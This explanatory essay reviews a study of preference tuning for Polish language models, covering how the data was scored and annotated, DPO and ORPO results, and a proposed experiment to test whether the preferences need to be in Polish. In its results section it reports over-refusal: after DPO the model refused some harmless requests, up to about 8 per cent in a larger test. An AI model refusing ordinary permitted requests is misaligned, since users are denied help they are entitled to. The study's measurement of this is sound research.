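The scoring could also let foreign-sounding Polish through. In each rated pair, the answer with the higher average score was marked as preferred if that average was at least 4.5. An answer that scored 2 for language and 5 on the other six criteria would average (2 + 6 × 5) / 7, or 4.57, so it could still be preferred.

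Tired annotators made mistakes in the answers they wrote, which reviewers had to correct. Annotators were also overloaded when comparing four long answers and tended to favour the first or last. The researchers shuffled the answers, let annotators switch between tasks, and kept the ranking prompts simple enough to produce shorter answers. They moved complicated prompts to the rating task, where annotators had less to compare. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the rankings contain less evidence about long, difficult answers.

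The final training set had 49,626 pairs. Seweryn and colleagues used it to train models that had already learned from Polish text and Polish example answers. One version used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and another used ORPO, a related method that also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. A model judge then compared their answers with reference answers. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the shares of answers with each fault were, in per cent:

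| Fault | Before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe than the reference | 16.02 | 0.00 | 2.21 |
| Less factual | 33.07 | 21.26 | 22.05 |
| Worse language | 6.63 | 4.42 | 2.76 |
| Less concise | 64.09 | 77.90 | 76.80 |
| Refused a harmless request | 0.00 | 3.94 | 0.00 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be chance. The percentages fit a test of 181 answers, of which 29 were less safe before training and none after DPO. The over-refusal rate of 3.94 per cent likewise fits five refusals in 127 requests, which would be weak evidence alone. But a separate test with 9,724 harmless prompts also found more refusals after preference tuning, up to about 8 per cent in the worst case.

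The change in language is harder to interpret. The judge found only about 12 faulty answers before training, eight after DPO and five after ORPO, but it probably overlooks many language faults, and it didn't measure foreign-sounding text separately. The models also became less concise, although conciseness was one of the seven criteria, so scoring a quality doesn't guarantee that training improves it.

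The study shows that preference tuning with Polish data can make a Polish model much safer. Seweryn and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on English or translated preferences, so the study can't show that the data had to be Polish. In the RefusEU experiment, English pairs alone removed nearly all of a Llama model's harmful answers in Polish. English preferences might have improved safety just as much here, with either a smaller or an equal improvement in the model's Polish.

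### An experiment that would settle the question

To make the missing comparison, researchers would train copies of one model on three sets of preferences. A good starting point would be a PLLuM model that has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

| Version | Requests and answers | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| English | English speakers write the requests and the good answers | English speakers |
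| Translated | The same pairs in Polish translation | The English speakers' choices stay |
| Polish | Polish speakers write requests on the same subjects and the good answers | Polish speakers |

A fourth copy gets no preference tuning and serves as a baseline. The three preference sets need the same number of pairs, similar lengths and the same share of refusals. In every set, people have to write the good answers and the same model has to supply the rejected ones. Otherwise, an advantage for the Polish version might only show that human answers are better than a model's. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ.

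If the team has the resources for a fifth version, Polish speakers could choose again between the translated answers. Comparing this version with the translated version would isolate the effect of who chooses, and comparing it with the Polish version would isolate most of the effect of the text.

The test prompts should be new and written by Poles. Native speakers who did not work on the training data then compare the replies without knowing which version of the model produced them, and score wording, forms of address and advice separately. About 780 clear choices per comparison would be enough to detect a 55 per cent preference. Refusals need a separate test with both harmful and harmless requests.

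| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The Polish version sounds best, but all three refuse equally well | English preferences are enough for safety but not for style |
| The translated and Polish versions are equally good, and better than the English one | Preferences need to be in Polish, but translation is good enough |
| The English version sounds more natural than the translated one | Translated answers do harm, and English preferences are safer than translated ones |
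| All three sound as foreign as the copy with no preference tuning | The fault comes from an earlier stage |

The Norwegian results make the third outcome plausible, because a model in that work stayed fluent as a result of never being trained to imitate translations. If the fourth outcome occurred, the team should correct the example answers next, because that takes far fewer resources than new pretraining.

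The main cost is writing the good answers. With 5,000 pairs per set and 15 minutes per answer, the English and Polish sets would take 2,500 hours, or about $62,500 at $25 an hour, not counting translation and rating. A team could start with 1,000 pairs per set for a fifth of that, but if it found no difference, the pairs might have been too few to change the model's style.
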